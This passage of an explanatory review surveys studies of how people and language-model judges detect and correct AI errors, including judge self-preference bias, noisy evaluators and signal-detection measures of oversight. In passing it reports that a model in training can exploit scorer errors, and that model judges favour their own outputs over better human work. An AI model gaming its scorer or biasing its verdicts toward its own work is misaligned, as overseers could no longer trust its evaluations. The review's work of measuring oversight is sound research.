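The requirement raised accuracy slightly in the simple comparison and made no difference in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent on the task. Typing in values takes time, so adjusting for time could have removed part of the requirement's real effect. These accuracy figures don't support the overall verdict in the paper's abstract, which presents the requirement as harmful because it made people more likely to accept wrong values.

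Beck and colleagues think people avoided rejecting values to save work, which would explain both changes. Some participants may also have discovered, while looking for the right value, that the one shown was right, but this would explain only the drop in false rejections. The researchers suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones. The first group would then probably reject more right values, and the second would have to catch those mistakes.

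The experiment used the first three tables to test whether early impressions matter. Half of the participants saw three correct values and half saw three wrong ones, and the two groups did about equally well on the other seven tables. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem, because anyone who didn't notice the early errors had no reason to trust the later values less.

Bonus pay also had little effect. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible participant, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a larger or more likely bonus. In the regression, people who spent longer on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

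### Were sceptics better reviewers?

Beck and colleagues surveyed people about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week before the task, but only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. Among those who had, people with more negative attitudes missed fewer errors but rejected more correct values, and they were more accurate overall. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, and they call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

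Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics, such as a habit of checking things carefully, could explain the result.

The mix of right and wrong values also favoured them. Because four of the seven scored values were wrong, someone who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57 percent, and someone who accepted everything would have scored 43. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

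| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values caught | 70% | 60% |
| Right values rejected | 35% | 30% |
| Accuracy if 4 in 7 values are wrong | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy if 1 in 10 values is wrong | 65.5% | 69.0% |

Each reviewer behaves the same way in both rows, but the sceptic is more accurate in one and the enthusiast in the other. They would be equally accurate if a third of the values were wrong. Most companies would stop using a system that was wrong more than half the time, so the lower error rate is closer to ordinary use.

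The finding that sceptics missed fewer errors doesn't depend on this arithmetic, and it matters where missing an error has very serious consequences. But reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare. For example, they may stop looking for them. Beck and colleagues couldn't test this because they kept the share of wrong values fixed in the scored tables.

### Teachers and wrong grades

Beck and colleagues told every participant that the values came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, varied the stated source. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI.

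A list told the teachers which of the student's five answers were right. In the harsh version four were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the generous version only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The given grade was therefore always three points off. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

| Given grade | Points off, colleague's grade | Points off, AI's grade | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
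|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given the grade. The paper describes the effect as 22 percent, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20, or 14 percent.

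When the grade was too generous, the label had no clear effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that its interval includes +0.30, the effect for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two cases. The separate estimates make this look less secure, because they differ by 0.41, with a margin of error of about 0.55 if they are independent.

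The label mattered less than the teachers' general tendency to leave part of the error in place. Even when the grade came from a colleague, they left on average 46 percent of the error in the harsh grades and 64 percent in the generous ones. These averages don't show whether some teachers missed the error or many corrected it only partly. The average gap would be 1.5 points if half of the teachers had kept the 5 and the other half had given the fair grade, or if every teacher had moved halfway to the fair grade.

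This is hard to attribute to a failure to detect the error, because the list marked every answer. Some teachers may have disagreed with the benchmark and wanted to give credit for effort, which could help explain why they left more of the error in the generous grades. Goulas and colleagues repeated the analysis with fair grades one point higher and lower and found similar effects of the label.

The paper's explanation for the AI effect is less convincing. Teachers rated the source's ability, responsibility and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent, and they attribute 73 percent of the effect to perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even in the harsh case. Perceived ability could explain the larger gap only if teachers corrected *less* when they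 thought the source was less able, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent grader. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have chosen ratings that justified the grades they had just given.

The effect for harsh grades appeared larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some intervals overlap.

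### When reviewing makes the results worse

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

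The last column below is calculated for those 40 mammograms, assuming that the figures for right suggestions apply to the 28 where the suggestion was right.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

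Accepting every suggestion would have given 70 percent accuracy. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. The others lost more accuracy by overriding correct suggestions than they gained by fixing wrong ones. They would have had to correct nearly half of the wrong suggestions to break even.

The less experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions and changed about one in five of the right ones. Too much trust explains only the first problem. Some of the changes to right suggestions may be ordinary disagreement between experts over neighbouring points on the scale.

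These figures don't show what the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

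### Editing translations and medical notes

Professional editors can fail in more ways than someone who only accepts or rejects a value. In the translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the six editors who worked without highlights caught some of the planted critical errors much more often than others. All six changed a passage where the researchers had added something that wasn't in the original. Four changed a wrong number. Only one changed a pair of swapped numbers, and all six left one of the wrong acronyms unchanged. Swapped numbers and wrong acronyms can read well, so an editor has to compare them with the source text to notice the error.

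Editors didn't always change highlighted errors. The highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty marked all 13 critical errors in both languages, and the editors who saw them changed 60 percent. The trained error detector marked only 62 percent of the errors, but the editors who saw its highlights also changed 60 percent. Several editors complained that the highlights were distracting and often marked correct text, and some said they ignored them.

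*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on AI code reviewers, describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews changed which parts of the code the developers focused on. They found a greater number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and they didn't finish sooner.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied errors that nobody had planted. Two groups edited French machine translations of abstracts about language technology. One group consisted of experts in that field, whom the researchers encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. The other consisted of translators, linguists and translation students. On 24 translations that both groups had edited, the researchers classified each change and each missed error:

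| What happened | Field experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Error repaired | 255 | 194 |
| Error replaced by another error | 30 | 33 |
| Error missed | 68 | 131 |
| Right text changed, still right | 99 | 49 |
| Right text changed, now wrong | 33 | 26 |

The field experts repaired 72 percent of the errors and the translators repaired 54 percent. Most of the difference came from the translators missing more errors, since each group made a wrong repair in about 9 percent of cases.

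The field experts made 132 needless changes and the translators made 75. About a quarter of the experts' needless changes introduced an error, compared with about a third of the translators'. Both groups fixed between seven and eight errors for each one they introduced. The experts' final versions contained 131 errors and the translators' contained 190, so counting only needless changes would have made the experts look like the worse editors.

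Knowing what the paper was supposed to say probably helped the experts. Minder and colleagues also suggest that the translators may have followed the professional rule of changing only what is necessary. The translator group had only four people, so one or two of them could have shaped its results. Readers can't calculate a corruption rate from the table, because the researchers didn't count the correct passages that stayed unchanged.

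Review can work very well when the reviewer knows what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent (presumably the share of notes with such errors). A clinician can compare a note with what they remember saying. But *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

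### Repairing a bug that the tests have already caught

Reviewers who can't find an error may still be able to fix it once they know it is there. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 917 students in an introductory programming course. The students described a program in words and an AI wrote it. If the program passed its hidden tests, the software usually replaced it with a version with a small planted bug. The students then saw which tests had failed, so they didn't have to detect the problem themselves.

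Students could edit the code or ask the AI again. With planted bugs, they more often edited the code, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the AI's own program had failed, they more often rewrote their request, for example by adding a missing condition. This makes sense because many of those failures came from an unclear or wrong request, while a program with a planted bug needed only a small change to work.

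The set-up may also have taught students to edit rather than ask again. Asking again seldom produced a working program, because the software planted a bug in nearly every program that would have passed. The higher success rate shows that students could often make a small repair, but not that they would have found the bug without a failing test.

### Task, effort or beliefs about AI?

Missed errors were the larger problem in most of these experiments. They made up 52 percent of the errors left in the field experts' translations and 69 percent of those left in the translators' work. The radiologists misread 55 to 80 percent of the wrongly labelled mammograms, compared with about 20 percent of the correctly labelled ones. The likely exception is the emissions task, where missed errors and false rejections occurred at similar rates, mainly because of one confusing table.

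The task seems to explain the biggest differences. In the emissions experiment, the catch rate was 51 points lower for values that broke a rule than for misspelt values, while requiring reviewers to supply a corrected value changed accuracy by two points at most. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

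The teachers left about half of the error in the harsh grades. The tendency to stay close to any number one has already seen is a likelier cause than a lack of knowledge or the effort of making a change. The teachers had all the information they needed, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They also had to enter a grade whether or not they agreed with the 5, so keeping it saved them no typing, though it may have saved some thought.

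Only Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much work a correction took. When rejecting a value took more work, people missed more errors but rejected fewer correct values, as one would expect if they simply needed to be more suspicious before rejecting a value. Whether this helps or hurts accuracy depends on how common errors are. If only one value in ten were wrong, avoiding false rejections would matter more for accuracy than it did in the experiment.

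The evidence is mixed on how beliefs about AI affect corrections. Teachers left 1.38 points of error in harsh grades that came from a colleague, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. In the field, by contrast, planners at one retailer made larger changes to forecasts from an AI than to those from the older system.

The teachers deferred to the AI despite their general scepticism. Their average willingness to let an AI grade students was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they left more of the error in its harsh grades. Employers might therefore gain little from using attitude surveys to choose reviewers. Matching reviewers to material they know well looks more promising, although none of these experiments compared the two approaches directly.

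## Judging a correction when the right answer is unknown

Every score described so far requires a reference answer. Reviewers at work often don't have one, and their review matters most in these cases because nothing else is likely to catch the error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems where a benchmark could show whether a fix worked. They contrast these with tasks where flawed human judgment lets an AI's errors go unnoticed.

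An evaluator without a reference answer has to rely instead on planted errors, the opinion of a person or a model, or a later outcome.

### Planted errors

An evaluator can plant an error in an output that seems correct, then judge the correction against the original. The results may not carry over to errors that arise naturally.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system that answers questions by querying databases and withholds answers it has little confidence in. When they planted errors in correct answers, checks that relied on a judge model led the system to withhold 70 to 90 percent of those answers. But its confidence score led it to withhold only 43.7 percent of the answers that were wrong to begin with.

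In one illustrative example, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical, and the system counts the rows whose location column names that state. It answers 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs and the arithmetic is correct, so a check for broken queries or invented numbers misses the error.

Venkat and Anjali also put 480 unaltered answers through the same checks, and the system withheld between a third and two fifths of them. It would therefore have withheld many of the answers with planted errors even without those errors.

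A reviewer's score on planted errors also depends on the mix of error types. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers, split evenly across categories. Every AI reviewer struggled with omissions, and all of them missed the same seven errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of calculation errors and 30 percent of omissions. It would catch 60 percent of an even mix of the two, but only 42 percent of real errors if four fifths of those are omissions. The benchmark also didn't count false alarms.

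Artificial errors may not be an adequate substitute for natural ones, even when the two closely resemble each other. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the artificial errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made on its own in multiplication problems, yet training on them did not teach models to correct themselves. Artificial errors might work better for testing correction than for training it.

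### Asking which version is better

In a blind comparison, a judge sees the base output and the corrected output in random order, without knowing which is which. Hiding the labels helps prevent bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a model that a text is its own or another's biases its verdict.

But a judge can prefer a version that is wrong. In the earlier contract example, "The contract is renewed on 3 July" and "The contract starts on 3 June" are both wrong. Someone who can't read German can't tell which is better and will probably choose whichever reads more naturally. The comparison is also only partly blind if corrections tend to be longer or more polished, since a judge can soon learn to spot them.

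A second expert can judge the content, but experts disagree, as METR's maintainers did with some of their projects' earlier decisions. Some disagreement is legitimate because there is often more than one right answer. An expert who has seen the correction may also just accept it, so it is safer to have the expert work from the source material before seeing it.

A rubric, or list of requirements, makes such judgments more explicit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI, by the standards that apply to its employees. A person or model still has to decide whether the work meets each requirement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that models sometimes accept fragmentary evidence as full compliance, which would make a partial correction look complete. They also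 sometimes add requirements of their own, which would make a sufficient correction look like an undercorrection.

### How an unreliable judge invents corrections

Suppose a judge who is wrong 5 percent of the time scores 1,000 correct outputs twice, once as "before" and once as "after", though nobody has changed any of them. The judge's errors in the two rounds are independent.

Suppose the outputs stay the same between two rounds of judging. In the first round, the judge labels 50 outputs as wrong and 950 as right. In the second, it labels 95 percent of the 50 as right, so about 48 seem to have recovered, an apparent recovery rate of 95 percent. It also labels 5 percent of the 950 as wrong, so about 48 seem corrupted.

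An error rate of 5 percent is not especially pessimistic, since second contractors in the CriticGPT study disputed 6 percent of the "flawless" answers even without the critic.

The number of false recoveries doesn't depend on how accurate the system is. Any unchanged output, right or wrong, has a 0.05 × 0.95 chance of going from "wrong" to "right", which is 4.75 percent. The apparent recovery rate does depend on accuracy, because it divides these cases by the number of outputs that looked wrong at first:

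| True accuracy | Look wrong at first | Seem to recover | Apparent recovery rate | Apparent corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 140 | 47.5 | 34% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 47.5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The illusion is worst for very accurate systems, which are also the easiest for a corrector to harm. The net change is much more reliable because false recoveries and false corruptions cancel out on average.

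### Repeated judgments and unchanged controls

The simplest precaution is to judge an output only once if the corrector left it unchanged, and use that verdict for both the original and the corrected version. This prevents false changes in the verdict when the text is identical, but they can still occur when the edit is trivial, such as replacing "expires" with "ends".

Repeating each judgment and taking the majority also reduces errors. If three judgments each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. At a true accuracy of 90 percent, this lowers the apparent recovery rate for unchanged outputs from 34 to 7 percent. If all the outputs are right, however, the rate rises from 95 to 99 percent, because about seven in 1,000 are judged wrong at first and nearly all of those are judged right later. An evaluator should therefore report the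 number of outputs first judged wrong as well as the recovery rate.

Asking the same model three times may only repeat its mistake, so it is better to ask different models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. The models still share some errors, so a majority vote will help less than the calculation above suggests.

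Unchanged control items measure how much noise remains. The evaluator mixes unedited outputs with the corrected ones, has the judge score all of them twice, and counts the apparent changes among the unedited ones. Suppose a corrector recovers 60 of 1,000 outputs and corrupts 20. If the judge gets 5 percent of its scores wrong, it will report about 98 recoveries and 62 corruptions. The controls show about 48 of each per 1,000, and subtracting these leaves 50 and 14. These counts are slightly low because the judge's errors also hide some real changes, but they are far closer to the true counts than the raw ones.

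Controls of this kind detect random errors but not a judge's consistent preference for one style, because a judge with that preference will give an unchanged output the same verdict twice.

### Judges that prefer their own work

Model judges have one such preference that matters a great deal for corrections. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. The researchers measured the bias for each answer as:

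bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is 2. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Every judge ranked the same answer, so writing good answers doesn't by itself give a model a high bias score. The measure doesn't show whose ranking was right, and a model may favour its own answers because it applies the same criteria when it judges as when it writes.

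Hiding the names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. It persisted with and without a rubric. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges preferred an output more strongly when they recognised it as their own, and that familiar wording did not fully explain this. But the preference isn't universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

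Comparisons with human work matter most for oversight. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's tasks and found that none met the standard for employees and that they preferred their own output to better human work. If one of them judged a person's correction of its output, it could easily mistake an improvement for damage.

A judge model will tend to overrate whichever version its own model family wrote, whether that is the correction or the original output. The best choice is a panel of judges from families that wrote neither version.

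A consistent bias is especially harmful if developers train a corrector on the judge's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score answers during training, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can find and exploit can make progress stall or collapse. It recommends measuring a judge on the outputs of the model in training, since the judge's errors change as that model improves.

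### Translation without references

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) shows these problems together. The researchers built reference translations for a machine translation competition in 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and the researchers selected one translation of each document using scoring models that use only the source and the translation. GPT-5.5 then edited the selected translations, given the quality scores and the three best candidates.

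| Version | Documents changed | Source details kept | Documents in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected translations | – | 86.3% | 154 |
| Edited with scores | 99.5% | 83.9% | 21 |
| Edited with scores and marked errors | 99.9% | 83.4% | 24 |
| Edited with strict instructions | over 98% | 91.1% | 19 |

"Source details" are the web addresses, user names, hashtags and numbers that a translation should preserve. With the first two prompts, GPT-5.5 rewrote almost everything and lost some of these details. The strict prompt described the scores as noisy and told the model to change only errors it had confirmed. This more than reversed the loss, but the model still edited nearly every document, and about as heavily as before.

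Kanojia and colleagues think a flagged score can lead a model to change what was already right. This is plausible, but all three prompts showed the scores, so there is no comparison without them. The looser prompts also let GPT-5.5 merge the best parts of several candidates, and the strict one ran with more reasoning effort. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

The scoring models were poor judges of the editing. They rated all three edited versions as worse than the selected translations, partly because they had given high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. For one film transcript that needed a Kazakh translation, all three scoring models gave their best score to a Russian one. Adding more scoring models of the same kind would not have helped. A simple language-identification program flagged 154 translations as being in the wrong language, and a penalty based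 on it removed all of them from the final selection. Nine of the 154 were Indonesian texts that the program had mistaken for Malay.

On an earlier set of translations with human ratings, the scoring models picked the better of two translations 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Small differences between their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether any single correction helped.

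Human ratings of the final selected translations arrived after the work was finished. The selected translations by GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about two points out of 100 of the strongest competitors, but those by smaller open models scored 14 to 17 points below those competitors on the same passages. The scoring models had evidently overrated many of the open models' translations.

The finished references worked about as well as a human reference for ranking the competing systems, but they seem to have given an advantage to GPT-5.5, which had written 23 percent of them. It came first when a program compared the competitors' translations with these references, but eighth in the human ratings.

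The human raters didn't score the fully edited versions. The final selection used GPT-5.5's edits in only 29 documents, so the ratings can't show whether the strict editing improved the translations.

### When nobody sees what the original would have done

A more general problem than noise in judging a correction by later outcomes is that acting on the correction can hide what would have happened without it. Suppose an AI system forecasts demand for 100 units, a planner cuts the forecast to 80, and the shop stocks 80 and sells them all. The correction looks perfect because sales matched the new forecast, but 100 customers may have wanted to buy a unit.

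Sometimes the outcome is visible for only one kind of correction. If an AI recommends refusing a loan and a bank officer grants it, the bank will learn whether the customer repays. If the AI recommends granting the loan and the officer refuses, the bank can't learn whether the customer would have repaid, so the officer's needless refusals never appear in the records as mistakes.

Reviewers tend to correct the cases that look worst, so comparing corrected cases with uncorrected ones doesn't show whether the corrections helped. A fair comparison requires leaving a random share of the corrections unapplied. The reviewer checks every case as usual, without knowing which corrections will take effect. For each changed output, the evaluator then randomly uses either the correction or the original, and compares the average outcomes of the two groups.

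Suppose 2,000 outputs receive corrections and the evaluator withholds 200 of them, using the original outputs instead. Things go badly in 12 percent of the cases with the original output and 8 percent of those with the corrected one. The estimated benefit is four percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the corrections might have done nothing. Splitting the cases equally would narrow the interval to between 1 and 7 points. A small holdout exposes fewer people to uncorrected outputs, but the evaluator has to wait longer for a clear answer.

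Like before-and-after totals, a holdout measures only the net effect, because each case has only one visible outcome. In this example, the corrections may have prevented 4 bad outcomes per 100 cases and caused none, or prevented 12 and caused 8.

Withholding a correction that probably prevents serious harm would be wrong. If a pharmacist notices that an AI has recommended ten times the right dose, a random draw should not decide what the patient receives. Withholding corrections at random is easier to defend when qualified people are unsure which version is better and any harm would be small and easy to undo. Even then, people whose health or money is at stake should normally have a say in whether they take part.

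An evaluator can sample only such cases, but the estimate then applies only to them. For the serious ones, the best available substitute may be to have an independent expert examine both the original and the corrected output, though such judgments have weaknesses.

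## What the pattern of failures says about the quality of oversight

A reviewer who misses many errors may be unable to recognise them, or may suspect them but hesitate to make changes. The two problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is present. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out weak signals from noise, describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold is how much suspicion they need before making a change.

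In the simplest version, every output arouses some suspicion, and the reviewer changes the output if the suspicion is above the threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some right outputs arouse more than some wrong ones. The theory assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all.

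Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. The threshold, c, is zero when it lies halfway between the two peaks. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to make changes, and one with a negative c makes them readily.

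### Two reviewers with the same skill

Reviewer A changes 60 percent of wrong outputs and 2 percent of right ones. Reviewer B changes 90 percent of wrong outputs but also 15 percent of right ones. A's d′ is 0.25 + 2.05 and B's is 1.28 + 1.04, so both are about 2.3. They tell right from wrong about equally well, but A's threshold for changing an output is 0.90 and B's is −0.12.

Suppose that every wrong output they change becomes right and every right output they change becomes wrong. The net gain then depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with:

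| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 − 10 = +290 | 450 − 75 = +375 |
| 100 | 60 − 18 = +42 | 90 − 135 = −45 |
| 10 | 6 − 20 = −14 | 9 − 149 = −140 |

B is the better reviewer when a system is wrong half the time, but does harm once fewer than 14 percent of outputs are wrong. A does harm only below about 3 percent. If a company hired B to check a weak model and then bought a stronger one, B could go from useful to harmful without reviewing any differently.

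The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) notes for people who work with automated aids. If λ is again the number of repairs needed to make up for one harmful change, then:

best c = ln(λ × right outputs per wrong output) / d′

With λ at 1, the best threshold is 0.95 (close to A) when one output in ten is wrong and zero (close to B) when half are. If fixing an error is worth ten times the harm of a needless change, B beats A by 765 points to 582 even when only one output in ten is wrong.

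For a system that is 99 percent accurate, again with λ at 1, the best threshold is about 2. A reviewer with the same sensitivity as A and B would then catch only 20 percent of the errors, change fewer than one right output in a thousand, and improve the total by about one output per thousand. Raising the threshold stops such a reviewer from doing net harm, but a gain large enough to justify the review would require better sensitivity.

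Real reviewers showed a similar pattern in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI that got worse over four blocks of ten recordings. When the AI was right 90 percent of the time, the physicians were right 81 percent of the time, so they made its results worse. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the physicians were right 58 percent of the time, so they improved on its results. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

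### Signal detection in studies of oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory to study how well people catch an AI's errors, including unfair decisions. Two experiments have since found that the way an AI presents its work can change a reviewer's threshold.

Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some participants also saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present, lowering the response criterion c by 0.19 to 0.34. They had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy, so an evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed this shift.

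People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but similar thresholds. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices, but the participants were members of the public, so the results don't support a claim that strong. The experiment also measured the threshold for reporting a theme, not for overruling the AI, so it doesn't show whether recommendations make people more or less willing to correct an AI.

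*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as the reviewers. They checked restaurant recommendations against requirements such as a low price and good service, using excerpts from customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the excerpts always included the evidence of it. The researchers varied how much the recommending AI appeared to say about its own checks.

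The models reviewing the recommendations caught almost every error, with or without a long, confident account. But a detailed account raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39 percent to 60 percent. Most of the increase came from three open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' threshold moved while their sensitivity stayed the same. The evidence about sensitivity is thin because the models missed only about four of 285 errors without an account and none with a detailed one. When a reviewer catches every error, the formula for sensitivity (d′) gives an infinite value, so the researchers applied a standard correction to get a finite number.

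The drawbacks are clearer. By their calculation, if half of the recommendations are wrong, a detailed account is worth having only if missing an error is at least about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation. If only one in ten were wrong, missing an error would have to be about 135 times as bad.

### Where the theory falls short

Signal detection theory covers how well reviewers detect errors, but not how well they fix them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task and intervention as a separate process. In the two-reviewer example, if only half of the wrong outputs that the reviewers change become right, A's gain at 100 errors falls from 42 to 12, and B's lead at 500 errors shrinks from 85 to 10.

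A single d′ can also hide large differences in how well people detect different kinds of error. If people in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected 10 percent of ordinary correct values, their d′ would be about 2.2 for misspelt values and 0.8 for values that broke a rule.

The assumption of two equally wide bell curves may be wrong too, in which case A and B might not be equally skilled. One pair of rates per reviewer isn't enough to test this, but an evaluator can ask reviewers to rate their suspicion of each output from 1 to 5, calculate H and F at each cut-off, and check whether d′ stays the same.

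The theory also doesn't define what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker acknowledge that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how many unfair outputs a reviewer caught. Two evaluators with different standards could give the same reviewer very different scores.

### Judgment and readiness to overturn

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could decide when to overturn a recommendation from a flawed simulator, a program that predicts how fast different designs for a computer system will run. The researchers changed one calculation in the simulator, then asked a model to choose the best of four designs.

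The problems came in pairs. In both problems in a pair, the flaw altered the simulator's predictions, and the simulator recommended the same design. According to the unaltered simulator, that design was still the best in one problem but not in the other. A model that always trusted the simulator, or never did, could therefore get at most one problem in each pair right.

Let U be the accuracy on problems where the recommendation was right, and O the accuracy on problems where it was wrong. The two measures are:

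judgment = (U + O) / 2

disposition = (U − O) / 2

A model that always follows the simulator scores 50 for judgment and +50 for disposition. After each model had chosen a design, the researchers asked it to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered. These are results for three of the 13 models, each of which made 174 choices:

| Model | Choices fixed | New errors | Judgment | Disposition |
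|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 10 | 51 → 63 | +48 → +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 15 | 51 → 52 | +49 → +30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 1 | 88 → 95 | −11 → −3 |

Sol and Terra initially followed the simulator almost every time, and the review made both more willing to overrule it. Sol corrected three choices for every one it made wrong. Terra's willingness to overrule the simulator increased nearly as much, but its judgment about when to do so hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra initially overruled the simulator too often, rejecting 20 correct recommendations, and the review restored 14 of them.

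Judgment depends on a reviewer's threshold as well as sensitivity. Reviewers A and B have the same d′, but this formula gives A a judgment of 79 and B a judgment of 87.5, because B's threshold is better suited to a test in which half of the recommendations are wrong. Some of Sol's 12-point gain could come from a better threshold too. The counts are also weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each model attempted the same 58 problems three times.

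The review prompted Sol to read more of the code as well as reconsider its answer. Sol had opened the flawed part of the simulator's code in only 4 percent of first attempts, but in 80 percent of attempts by the end of the review. Hwang and colleagues note that the extra reading, the extra computation and the doubt raised by the question could all have contributed, and they ran no control to separate these effects.

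Across all the models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Adding up the published counts gives 319 such choices. In 190 the model kept a wrong recommendation (undercorrection), in 102 it abandoned a right one (needless change), and in 27 it replaced one wrong design with another (wrong repair).

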